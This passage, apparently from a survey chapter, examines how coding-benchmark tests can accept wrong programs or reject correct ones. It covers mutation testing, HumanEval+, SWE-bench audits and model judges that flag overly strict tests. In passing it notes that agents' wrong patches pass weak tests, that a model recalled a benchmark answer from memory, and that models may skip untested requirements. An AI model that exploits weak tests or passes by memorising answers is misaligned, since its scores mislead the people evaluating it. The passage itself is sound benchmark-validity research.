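```python
def dedupe(items: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return [2] if 0 in items else [1, 3]
```

The code returns `[1, 3]` for `[3, 1, 3]` and `[2]` for `[0, 0, 2]`, as the tests require. It also returns `[1, 3]` for `[5]`, which is wrong under any reading of "without duplicates".

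A test rejects a faulty program only if it runs the faulty code on an input where the fault changes the result and compares that result with a correct expected value. Coverage measures only whether the tests run the code. Mutation testing also measures whether they detect a changed result, but only for deliberately planted faults.

### Line and branch coverage

While line coverage counts the lines that run, *branch coverage* counts the outcomes of each decision, so an `if` is fully covered only when its condition has been both true and false. A longer version of `dedupe` shows the difference:

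```python
def dedupe(items: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

The test `assert dedupe([3, 1]) == [3, 1]` runs every line, but its input has no duplicates, so the condition is true for both elements. A program that returns its input unchanged would also pass. Full branch coverage requires an input with a duplicate, and a test that checks the result for that input would reject the program.

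Coverage does not depend on a test's assertions. A test that calls `dedupe([3, 1, 3])` and ignores the result covers the whole one-line reference solution. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If a description requires special treatment of negative numbers and the solution has no branch for them, there is no uncovered line to report. Builders measure coverage on the reference solution, so a submitted program may contain branches that the tests never take.

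The original `dedupe` item has full coverage by either measure. Its function body is a single line, and the input `[0, 0, 2]` makes `if x` both true and false.

### The mutation score

*Mutation testing* starts from copies of the reference solution, each with one small deliberate change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`. Each copy is a *mutant*, and a good suite should reject it. Some changes don't affect the output for any input, so no test could reject these *equivalent* mutants, and the score leaves them out:

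mutation score = mutants rejected ÷ non-equivalent mutants

Here are five mutants of the `dedupe` reference solution:

| Change | Result for `[3, 1, 3]` | Result for `[0, 0, 2]` | Verdict of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove `if x` | `[1, 3]` | `[0, 2]` | Reject |
| Replace `if x` with `if not x` | `[]` | `[0]` | Reject |
| Replace `if x` with `if x > 0` | `[1, 3]` | `[2]` | Accept |
| Replace `sorted` with `list` | `[1, 3]` | `[2]` | Accept |
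| Replace `if x` with `if x != 0` | `[1, 3]` | `[2]` | Accept (equivalent) |

The tests reject two of the four non-equivalent mutants, a score of 50%. They accept `if x > 0`, which also drops negative numbers, because no test contains one. They accept `list` because the standard version of Python happens to store the values 1 and 3 of a set in ascending order. One more test rejects both:

```python
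assert dedupe([8, -1, 8]) == [-1, 8]
```

The mutation score is now 100%, but every correct program still fails. The score measures how well the tests detect changes to the reference solution, even where the reference contradicts the description. Here, a perfect score requires rejecting the mutant without `if x`, the only one of the five that handles zeros correctly. The new test does catch the loss of negative numbers, which is a real fault, but it also enforces ascending order, which the description doesn't specify.

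Human-written code can depart from its description in the same way. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write a function for jansson, a C library for JSON data. According to its description, the function returns the number of elements in an object, or 0 if its argument is not an object. The project's code returned −1 in that case, while all three models wrote versions meant to return 0, though none compiled, for an unrelated reason. If a pipeline used the project's code as the reference solution, changing −1 to 0 would create a mutant, and a test that rejected it would raise the mutation score.

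Despite this limit, mutants can show how much model-written tests leave unchecked. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents written requirements from eight open-source projects and hid the code that implemented them. Tests written by Codex CLI with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed on the real code most often, at 82.8%. But only 33.8% of its attempts produced a passing test that also rejected every mutant the developers' own test rejected. This criterion is strict, since a developer's test rejected about 120 mutants on average, but requiring only 95% of those rejections raised the share to just 53.9%. Qi and colleagues note that a test that misses some mutants may still satisfy the wording of the requirement. Even so, a model-written test that passes on the reference solution may check much less than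 a developer's test would.

### Property-based testing

A *property-based test* generates many random inputs and checks a general statement about each result, so nobody has to work out individual answers. For `dedupe`, the test could run this function on hundreds of random lists:

```python
def check(items: list[int]) -> None:
    result = dedupe(items)
    assert len(result) == len(set(result))
    assert set(result) == set(items)
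```

The first assertion requires that no value appear twice, and the second requires the result to contain the same values as the input. Both come from the description, and neither restricts the order, so a program may sort the values or keep their original order. The reference solution fails on the first list that contains a zero.

Passing hundreds of random inputs is weak evidence of correctness if the property is incomplete. With only the first assertion, a function that always returns an empty list would pass. Even a complete property can miss a fault that appears only on inputs the generator rarely produces, such as very long lists.

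Writing a suitable property for every description is hard to automate, so *CODE2BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checks only that a submission's output equals the reference solution's. The pipeline takes functions from recent GitHub code and generates about 500 inputs for each, including boundary cases such as zeros and empty lists. It keeps a function only if these inputs reach 100% branch coverage of the original code. The benchmark has 660 tasks in Python and Java.

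The coverage requirement removes test suites that leave part of the reference solution untested. It also removes functions with branches that no input can reach, such as a check for a state that should never occur, so the benchmark contains less defensive code than real projects do. But `dedupe` would easily meet the requirement, and the zeros in the generated inputs would repeat its bug in many more tests.

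On the Python tasks that need no libraries, an average of 6.94% of submissions passed at least 98% of the tests but not all of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that these programs would have passed a conventional small test suite. That is probably true of many of them, since a program that fails 2% of the inputs passes ten randomly chosen tests about 82% of the time, although edge cases chosen by hand would catch more errors than random tests. Some of these submissions may be correct, however. A model wrote the final task descriptions, and if a description omits an edge case, a reasonable solution can differ from the reference on just those inputs.

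### EvalPlus and the 2023 expansion of HumanEval

The practice of adding tests to an existing coding benchmark goes back to EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, applied to HumanEval. The original benchmark had an average of 9.6 tests for each of its 164 tasks. EvalPlus adds more in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, then suggests about 30 new inputs per task.
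2. A program makes random changes to these inputs, such as adding one to an integer or repeating an item in a list, to produce up to 1,000 more.
3. Hand-written conditions, such as `n > 0`, filter out invalid inputs for 83 of the tasks.
4. The reference solution supplies the expected output for each remaining input.

The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per task. Nearly all scores fell when Liu and colleagues tested 26 models on it, with GPT-4's dropping from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests but overtook it on the new ones.

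In one task, a program must return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's solution sorted them but then converted the list to a set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed the original tests because Python happened to return the values in ascending order, as it does for the `list` mutant of `dedupe`. A new input with the values 6, 8 and 1 exposed the mistake. The stricter test is fair here because the task description requires a sorted result.

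Step 4 would create a circular oracle if the reference solutions were wrong, so Liu and colleagues wrote new ones and compared them with the originals. They found defects in 18 of the originals: ten had incorrect logic, five mishandled edge cases and three were too slow. One function, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so without a pair of brackets the 30-day limit applied to every month. None of the original tests revealed this. Without the repair, any program that accepted the date would have failed the added tests.

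Liu and colleagues also tested how well coverage and mutants identify useful tests. They reduced HumanEval+ to small suites, each of which either kept the full suite's branch coverage, rejected the same mutants, or rejected the same wrong programs by other models. The table shows how many wrong solutions each suite caught that the original HumanEval tests had missed. The counts follow from the published pass rates, with one solution per task.

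| Model | Full HumanEval+ | Same branch coverage | Same mutants rejected | Same wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| ChatGPT | 16 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| CodeGen 16B | 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| StarCoder | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The reduced suites averaged 11 to 14 tests per task. The suite chosen for branch coverage covers as many branches as the full suite but caught only 4 of GPT-4's 20 wrong solutions. Choosing tests that catch mutants worked somewhat better, and choosing tests that catch other models' wrong solutions worked much better than either. The tests for each model were chosen using only other models' wrong solutions, so the result suggests that different models tend to fail on the same inputs. Wrong solutions from a new model with unusual mistakes could still pass such a suite.

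### Stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified

Repository tasks are harder to strengthen because random inputs are of little use when a test has to set up a database or a web request. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to write new tests for all 500 SWE-bench Verified items. The method combines coverage with mutants:

1. GPT-5 writes tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message.
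2. Program analysis finds the lines connected to the patch, and GPT-5 writes tests for those that no test has run.
3. GPT-5 writes mutants of the reference patch that contain a subtle fault but still pass the original tests. Three model judgements, decided by majority, determine whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference patch.
4. If the tests accept a non-equivalent mutant, GPT-5 adds a test that rejects it. If they reject an equivalent one, GPT-5 loosens the tests responsible.

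Yu and colleagues then regraded 11,041 patches from the top 30 leaderboard submissions, all of which had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. When Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

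The initial tests rejected at least one patch on 190 items. Adding tests for uncovered lines raised the count to 198, and adding the mutant stage raised it to 251. As with HumanEval+, covering more of the code helped much less than looking for wrong programs that pass the tests.

SWE-Bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified but did not have better tests. The same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on 150 SWE-Bench Pro items, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

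Some of the rejected patches may be correct. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests and found that those for 53 items still enforced details of the reference patch, despite the loosening steps. They corrected these tests by hand before reporting the main result. Excluding the 53 items gives a more cautious estimate of 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the total.

Their leading example shows why it is difficult to judge whether a patch is wrong. It concerns a request for Django, a Python web framework, to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, and the reference patch converts the password to one. Twenty-five submitted patches omit the conversion, so they fail if the configured password is a number. The original tests used only a string password. The new test reveals a real difference in behaviour, but the issue,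 as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Whether the 25 patches are wrong depends on whether a careful programmer should have expected numeric passwords.

Two earlier methods also look for weak tests in SWE-bench. UTBoost asks a model for additional test cases. Yu and colleagues report that these tests rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, on 10 items. PatchDiff generates tests that expose differences in behaviour between a submitted patch and the reference patch (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*). A difference shows where to look, but someone still has to decide which behaviours the issue allows.

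### Broken copies of a reference solution

An easier way to create wrong solutions is to remove part of a correct one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Veritas* while auditing graders for agent tasks, including those in DeepSWE, the benchmark whose reference solutions Kim had run. They excluded seven DeepSWE items whose reference patch failed or gave unstable results, then removed one *hunk*, a block of neighbouring changes, at a time from each remaining patch. On 36 of 106 items, at least one shortened patch still received full marks.

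That result is striking because Zhang and colleagues considered this benchmark's tests the strongest they examined. The shortened patches are all incomplete compared with the reference patch, but the description may not always require the removed block. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed single lines instead. A patch with one line missing got full marks on 50 items, but on at least 18 of those the line was a comment or documentation, so they reported only the hunk figure. The 36 items are strong candidates for repair, and a reviewer should check what each missing hunk did.

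The fact that tests reject crude mutants is weak evidence that they are good. Zhang and colleagues deleted one added line from the reference patches of 131 SWE-bench Verified items. The official tests rejected all the damaged patches, apart from two items in the wider sample with unstable verdicts. Yet Yu and colleagues reported that wrong patches by real agents had passed on half of the benchmark's items. A missing line often breaks a program in an obvious way, but an agent's patch usually works in the cases it was written to handle.

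*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares planted faults with agents' mistakes on a single benchmark of 110 tasks, in which an agent adds missing features to games built with Unreal Engine. A model helped draft 567 valid mutants of the reference solutions for 72 of the tasks, and the tests rejected 550 of them, a mutation score of 97.0%. La and colleagues call this an upper bound because they had used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests.

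A test can also miss a fault by checking the wrong part of the system. In a multiplayer game, the server may calculate a player's health correctly but never send the new value to the other players' machines. A test that checks only the server would still pass. La and colleagues planted 67 faults in communication or server authority, and the tests caught 65. Of those 65, 51 were caught only by tests that inspected another player's copy of the game.

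Mutants may not resemble the errors agents make, so La and colleagues also examined 1,210 submissions from agents. Of the 493 that passed every test that didn't run a full game session, 209 failed at least one that did. Without the full-session tests, the agents' scores would have been 12.7 to 20.9 percentage points higher. Two experts reviewed 195 graded submissions against the task descriptions and agreed with every verdict. Their review is better evidence of sound grading than the 97% mutation score, because they judged real submissions and did not treat the reference solution as the standard.

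### Why one wrong solution is enough

A single program can prove that a test suite is too weak if it belongs to *A*, the set of programs the tests accept, but not to *C*, the set that satisfies the description. Running the tests shows whether the program is in *A*. To show that it is not in *C*, a reviewer needs only one valid input for which its output contradicts the description. For the program at the start of this section, the input `[5]` is enough, because the output `[1, 3]` contains values that are not in the input list.

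It is harder to prove that a test suite rejects correct solutions than to prove that it accepts wrong ones. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a failing patch is not proof by itself, since the patch may be wrong. A reviewer would have to show that it satisfies the description on every relevant input, and the description is usually informal. By contrast, a single wrong solution that passes proves that the tests are too weak, so generating wrong solutions is useful even if most of them reveal nothing.

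A program that passes the tests proves them too weak only if someone establishes that the program is wrong. In their audit of Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues automatically damaged reference solutions, for example by cutting a script short, multiplying a number in an output file by 1.1 or reversing a comparison. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 resulting candidates. A review found that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement of their task, so accepting them was correct. The other ten violated a requirement and exposed weak tests in 6 of the 33 tasks.

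## Task descriptions and tests that disagree

Making a test suite stricter can cause it to reject correct programs, if the new tests require behavior that the description doesn't specify. The tools described so far read or run the code without comparing it with the description. A person or a model has to read the description alongside the tests to notice a disagreement, as AutoCodeGen's critic does.

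Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, a system for auditing coding benchmarks, express the requirement with three sets of behaviour. Let *B*(*T*) be the behaviour that the tests demand, *B*(*d*) the behaviour that the description requires, and *B*(*r*) the behaviour of the reference solution. In a well-formed item,

*B*(*T*) ⊆ *B*(*d*) ⊆ *B*(*r*).

In a consistent item, the tests require nothing beyond the description, and the reference solution does everything the description requires. Running the reference solution against the tests confirms only that the solution does what the tests require, or *B*(*T*) ⊆ *B*(*r*). This check doesn't involve the description *d*, so it can't detect either defect in `dedupe`. The tests require ascending order and the reference solution produces it, but the description doesn't ask for it. The description also requires keeping zeros, which the reference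 solution doesn't do.

### Strict tests, incomplete descriptions and misleading ones

A disagreement can come from an *overly strict test*, which enforces a choice that the description leaves open, or from an underspecified description, which omits something the tests rightly require. It can also come from a *misleading description*, which points the solver towards behaviour that the tests reject. The order problem in `dedupe` can be any of these, depending on what the author wanted and wrote:

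| Defect | Description | What the author wanted | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | "Return the list without duplicates." | Any order | Make the test ignore order |
| Underspecified description | "Return the list without duplicates." | Ascending order | Add "in ascending order" |
| Misleading description | "Return each value once, in order of first appearance." | Ascending order | Correct the description |

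In all three cases the test requires `[1, 3]` for `[3, 1, 3]`, and a program that returns `[3, 1]` fails. A reader can't tell from the item's text whether the test is too strict or the description is underspecified, because the wording is the same in both rows. A builder has to decide whether the tested detail matters. If the pipeline writes the code first, there may be no earlier intention to consult, and fixing either the test or the description makes the item sound as far as order is concerned.

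Writing the description first does not prevent the problem. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) studies models that write code and then tests for it, and warns that an ambiguous description can lead to the same wrong interpretation in both. The code then passes the tests in the sandbox despite the error.

### Cases from real projects

The SWE-bench Verified item pylint-4551 has overly strict tests. It asks for Python type hints to appear in the class diagrams that one of Pylint's tools draws. The reference solution added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although the issue never mentions it. OpenAI reports that many valid solutions fail with an import error as a result. Type-checking the tests together with the reference solution would not expose the problem, because the reference solution defines the function.

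In django-16667, the test requires a return value that the issue doesn't specify. A Django form widget for choosing dates crashed when a request supplied a very large year, month or day, and the issue requests only a fix for the crash. The widget already had an error handler that returned the submitted values as a string for other invalid dates, so the obvious fix is to make that handler catch the new error too. The original fix instead returned the string "0-0-0", which the test requires. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, examined patches from fifteen systems. Thirteen extended the existing handler, and none of the fifteen passed.

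Sometimes the tests cover work that the description leaves out. The item sympy-18199 concerns a function in a mathematics library that finds the roots of equations in modular arithmetic. The description mentions only one problem to fix, a missing root at zero, but the original change fixed three separate issues, and the tests check all three. Models often fix the described problem correctly and fail on the other two.

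A misleading description can be worse for a careful solver than an incomplete description. OpenAI gives an example from SWE-Bench Pro in which a program must format entries in a table of contents. The description specifies the output down to individual spaces, and its examples have one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so a solver who copies the examples exactly will fail.

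The forum post *swe bench pro is even worse*, whose author used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen items, reports another contradiction. In the project flipt, a bug made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The tests from that version expect "false" for whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so a solution must reproduce the reference solution's mistake to pass, as with the `[2]` in `dedupe`.

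### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the items. The tests enforced implementation details in 35.5% of the items and checked for functionality missing from the description in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other problems.

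The 59.4% covers only audited items, which a strong model had trouble solving, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, as Gerek and colleagues also point out. It corresponds to about 82 items, or 16% of all 500. The 16% is the better figure to remember, though the true share could be higher because the audit didn't look for flaws in the other 362 items.

The second audit, from July 2026, covered SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter analyzed the descriptions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public items and flagged 286. OpenAI reviewed the flagged items in two ways. Agents repeatedly investigated each item inside its repository, where they could run tests and read nearby code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each item and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

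| Benchmark | Reviewed items | Reviewers | Judged defective | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | Engineers | about 82 | about 16% of 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 | Agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% of 731 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 | Engineers | 249 | 34.1% of 731 |

The SWE-Bench Pro percentages likewise treat every item outside the reviewed group as sound. They also include items whose main problem was weak tests, which was the engineers' choice for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' for 4.1%. For most items, the two reviews agreed on whether the item was broken, but they agreed less often on why. The engineers more often gave several reasons for the same item.

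Other audits of SWE-Bench Pro suggest a problem of similar scale. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by DeepSWE's creators in which the tests rejected a reasonable patch in 24.0% of 789 attempts. That figure is a share of attempts, so it can't be compared directly with a share of items. When Dan and colleagues repaired the benchmark, they found that unstated test requirements were the main defect in 141 items.

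All these items come from changes people made to open-source projects. The descriptions began as issues or commits, and programmers wrote most of the tests to check one particular change. The audits are therefore weak evidence of how often generated items are defective. They do show how much the execution checks miss, since these benchmarks require a reference solution that passes its tests and starting code that fails them. Human screening also missed defects, even though three experts reviewed each SWE-bench Verified item when OpenAI selected the 500 from 1,699 candidates in 2024. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing which items a strong model kept failing.

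There is less evidence on generated items, but missing requirements were also the most common defect that annotators found in AutoCodeBench.

Models can pass some defective items. By July 2026 the best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, more than the share of items that either review left unflagged, so they must have passed some of the items flagged as broken, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. OpenAI found a case of memory in SWE-bench Verified. The tests for django-14725 require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1, and it implemented it.

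### Asking whether every correct fix would pass

In their November 2026 study of what they call the *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu tried to detect overly strict tests without expert reviewers. They asked a model to imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the description but have not seen the tests or the original fix. Each imagined developer writes a correct fix, and the model is asked, "Would every such fix pass the evaluation tests?"

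The answer is a score from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 means that every reasonable fix would pass, and a score of 3 or 4 means that at least one would fail. The right-hand column shows how the scale applies to `dedupe`.

| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour that the description states almost word for word | The result contains no duplicates |
| 2 | Details that a careful reader would infer | `dedupe([])` returns `[]` |
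| 3 | Visible behaviour, but with one valid choice fixed among several | The result must be in ascending order |
| 4 | How the program works internally | A private helper called `_unique` must exist |

Two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each item separately. They see the description and the tests but not the reference solution or the repository. Each judge lists everything the tests require and marks each requirement as stated, settled by convention, or open. For every open requirement, the judge must describe a reasonable fix that would violate it or explain why none exists. The method uses the lower of the two scores, so it flags an item only if both judges give it at least 3.

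Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on items already known to be overly strict or sound. The overly strict items came from two earlier human audits. The sound ones were SWE-bench Verified items that all three original annotators had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved, using noticeably different patches. They tuned the prompt on 138 items and then scored another 206 once. The judges flagged 89% of the overly strict items and 4% of the sound ones. GPT alone would have flagged 18% of the sound ones, so requiring both judges to agree prevented most of its false alarms.

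One of the four false alarms was for an item whose test required a list without duplicates to be in a fixed order, the same defect as in `dedupe`. The item counted as sound because nearly all submissions happened to use the expected order. The judges were right to flag it under the strict validity condition, since a correct program that used another order would fail. The 4% may therefore overstate the judges' errors, although a builder with limited time could reasonably leave such an item until last.

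The judges detected strict items less reliably when descriptions were long. They found 97% of those from the original SWE-bench but only 78% of those from SWE-Bench Pro, whose descriptions include separate lists of requirements and interfaces. Generated items often have detailed descriptions too, so the detection rate for them may be closer to 78% than to 97%.

The judges then scored both benchmarks in full and flagged 117 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items (23%) and 258 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro items (35%). If the error rates from the test held for all of SWE-bench Verified, about 16 of its 117 flags would be false alarms, and the judges would have missed about 12 strict items. But the test contained mostly clear cases, and real benchmarks have many borderline ones. The false-alarm rate for SWE-Bench Pro is unknown because Aggarwal and Hu had no comparable set of sound items. Scoring all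 the items in the study cost $94, or about seven cents each, so a builder could afford to run this check on every generated item.

On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions solved a flagged SWE-bench Verified item, compared with 88% for an unflagged item. Annotators had rated the flagged items as harder on the whole, but the gap was above 50 percentage points at every difficulty level. This is consistent with the tests rejecting correct work. The judges could also be responding to some other feature of hard items, so the study changed the tests and graded the patches again.

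### What happens when the tests are loosened

A correct patch and a wrong one can fail the same test. Suppose one program turns `[3, 1, 3]` into `[3, 1]` and another returns `[3, 1, 3]` unchanged. The original `dedupe` test rejects both with the same kind of error, although the first program is correct under the description and the second does nothing. To tell them apart, someone has to compare each result with the description or write a test that ignores order:

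```python
assert sorted(dedupe([3, 1, 3])) == [1, 3]
```

This version accepts `[3, 1]` and still rejects the unchanged list, because sorting that list gives `[1, 3, 3]`.

Aggarwal and Hu did the same on a larger scale, in four steps:

1. They collected patches from the top 30 submissions that failed the tests for the requested change but broke nothing else. There were 2,186 such patches, on 108 of the 117 flagged items.
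2. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the requirements that the judges had identified. It saw the description, the tests and the original fix, but none of the failed patches. It could decline if it thought the tests were fair.
3. They kept the new tests only if the unrepaired code still failed, the original fix passed, and patches that had passed before still did.
4. They graded the failed patches again.

Claude declined to change 15 items and produced usable tests for the other 93. Of the 2,186 patches that had failed, 1,331 (61%) passed these tests. If all 1,331 were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 items, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

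Some of the 1,331 patches are probably wrong, because a looser test accepts more programs whether or not the original was too strict. A small change to the `dedupe` test shows how this can happen:

```python
assert set(dedupe([3, 1, 3])) == {1, 3}
```

This test also ignores order. The item would pass the standard execution check, because the reference solution passes the test and a stub that returns an empty list fails it. But the test converts the result to a set, which removes any duplicates before the comparison, so a function that returns its input unchanged also passes.

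To estimate the size of this effect, Aggarwal and Hu also asked Claude to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. When Claude was free to decline, it left all 79 of these items unchanged. When it had to loosen one requirement, 29% of the 417 previously failing patches passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five items, and Aggarwal and Hu read a few from each. In four of the five, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

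The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many flagged tests are too strict, but 61% is still an upper limit on the share of failed patches that are correct. The comparison is also not fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the judges and also edited the tests. Its decisions not to loosen unflagged tests therefore partly repeat its earlier judgments.

The item pylint-4661 shows that a test can conflict with its task description, and that loosening the test can make it accept patches the description doesn't support. The issue asks Pylint to stop storing data in a folder directly under the user's home directory and to follow a standard that puts it in `~/.local/share/`. The original fix used the cache directory instead, and the original test required that location. None of the top 30 submissions passed. After Claude loosened the test, all 30 did, including one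 that used the location named in the issue. But the new test accepts almost any full path that contains the name "pylint", so it would also pass a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for the same benchmark and found the opposite risk, because the new tests for 53 items enforced details of the reference patch. Any change to a test can create a false pass or a false fail, so after each change a builder should grade both a correct solution that differs from the reference patch and a plausible wrong one.

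### Descriptions written from scratch

These defects can also appear in descriptions written specifically for a benchmark, not just in those taken from old issues and pull requests. DeepSWE's 113 descriptions were all written from scratch, along with tests meant to accept any correct implementation, but Yao and colleagues classified 29 of the descriptions, about a quarter, as underspecified.

However, they use the word in a different sense. Their system looks for behaviour that the reference solution has but the official tests don't check, and writes a new test for it. If the description doesn't state the behaviour, and more than half of the models with passing solutions usually left it out, the system attributes the omission to the description. Such items are not well posed, but the gaps don't cause false fails in the published benchmark because no official test depends on them.

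One of the 29 items adds a setting to a text display that scrolls as new lines arrive. A flag called `is_following_end` must report whether the display is following the newest line. The description doesn't say what the flag should be when automatic scrolling is off and the display is already at the end. The reference solution sets it to false, while all 30 audited attempts set it to true. Both readings make sense. The official tests check the flag's initial value only with automatic scrolling on, when both readings give the same value.

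In another item, a monitoring program announces that a website has recovered after a set number of successful checks. The reference solution resets its success counter to zero before the announcement, but the description doesn't specify when the reset should happen. All seven audited attempts announced the recovery correctly and reported the completed count, which was 2 in the new test.

Gaps like these cause false fails when someone strengthens the tests by copying more of the reference solution's behaviour. This happened in the study when a cheaper version of the audit reused each new test on every solution to the same item. It rejected 1,822 DeepSWE solutions, but the full audit, which examined each solution separately, agreed with only about half of those rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified descriptions.

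The count of 29 is not exact. Models may leave out a requirement they understood, since nothing rewards them for untested work, or they may all misread a clear sentence in the same way. The method also can't find overly strict tests in DeepSWE, because it assumes that the official tests never require more than the description does.

E2E-SWE is closer to a generated benchmark. In each of its 186 items, a solver must build a whole program from a specification that an engineer and a model wrote together. Ding and colleagues required every tested behaviour either to appear in the specification or to follow from a standard convention in the field. If a test depended on a choice the specification left open, they either stated the choice or relaxed the test. Two models then reviewed the tests for different problems. One compared them with the original program without seeing the specification. The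 other compared them with the specification without seeing the program, so it couldn't fill gaps with knowledge a solver would lack.

After these repairs, Ding and colleagues ran four models once on every item and had Claude Opus 5 explain each failure. It attributed at least one failed test to the item in 29 of 744 attempts (3.9%). Without those tests, 16 more attempts would have passed. The 3.9% rate is much lower than the audits of SWE-Bench Pro found, although the comparison is rough because those audits counted items rather than attempts. The same kind of review had guided the repairs, so any defect that such a review tends to overlook would be missing from the 3.9%.

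### What a solver can be expected to infer

Programmers rarely receive complete instructions, and working out what a project expects is part of their job. From this point of view, many items described as underspecified are fair, and a benchmark that spelled out every detail would no longer test that skill. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, so it let its investigating agents read each repository.

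The judges in the study by Aggarwal and Hu had no such access, so they may have flagged details that a solver could have looked up. When Dan and colleagues had engineers check 200 items that automatic audits had flagged, 43 needed no change. A flag from a model that has read only the description and the tests is therefore a reason to recheck the item, but not enough to discard it.

But a convention makes an item fair only if the tests follow it. In django-16667, nearby code does suggest an answer, but thirteen of fifteen patches used it and failed. In django-11790, a login form has to limit the length of a username in its HTML. The test requires the program to store the limit as the integer 255. One rejected patch stored it as the string "255", as Django's own text field does, and produced the same HTML. In both cases, a solver who studied the repository carefully had more reason to choose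 the answer that the tests reject.

The argument is even weaker for small generated items, which have no surrounding repository. A solver who reads `dedupe` has only the sentence, the signature and general knowledge of Python, and none of these determines the order.

### Removing what the description does not support

Adding every tested detail to the description would make an item answerable, but it can also give away the solution. SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each issue, intended to make its tests fair. *swe bench pro is even worse* calls this "requirements inflation", because the lists often include details of the original fix that no test checks. These details leave the solver fewer decisions to make, and a correct program may break a written requirement that was unnecessary.

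*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the tests instead. Its pipeline turns existing code into training tasks for coding agents. A model chooses a feature, removes its code from the project and describes how the feature should behave. The model then writes tests and records which requirement each one covers. If the description specifies an error's type but not its wording, the test checks only the type.

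An agent next reviews every assertion for restrictions that the description doesn't support, such as exact wording, accidental ordering or internal structure. It replaces them with checks on behaviour and reruns the revised tests on the reference solution. If an assertion depends on a private name and no check on behaviour can replace it, the pipeline rejects the task. This choice would arise in pylint-4551, where the tests import `get_annotation`, but a test could inspect the finished diagram instead.

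For `dedupe`, the review should remove the order requirement, but it can't repair the lost zeros. Changing the expected result for `[0, 0, 2]` from `[2]` to a list that contains 0 and 2 would make the reference solution fail when the tests run again. In a later stage, a coding agent attempts each task four times, and another agent judges its programs against the description. If the second agent finds a correct program that the tests reject, or a wrong one that they accept, the pipeline discards the task. Any competent attempt at `dedupe` would keep the zeros and fail the tests, so this stage should catch the item.

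Ye and colleagues kept 5,545 tasks, and a model trained on them did better on three benchmarks than one trained on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks. That result supports the pipeline's filtering as a whole but doesn't measure the effect of reviewing assertions. The unfiltered tasks had skipped environment cleaning, repeated runs and the checks based on agents' attempts, whereas the assertion review happens earlier, when the pipeline writes its tests.

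## What agreement between models and solve rates add

Trying to solve an item can reveal a defect that a reader would overlook. Language models make it easy to collect several attempts per item, and a pipeline can filter on the results. An *agreement filter* keeps an item if independently sampled solutions behave alike. A *solve-rate filter* keeps or drops an item according to how many attempts pass its tests.

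### What a solve shows

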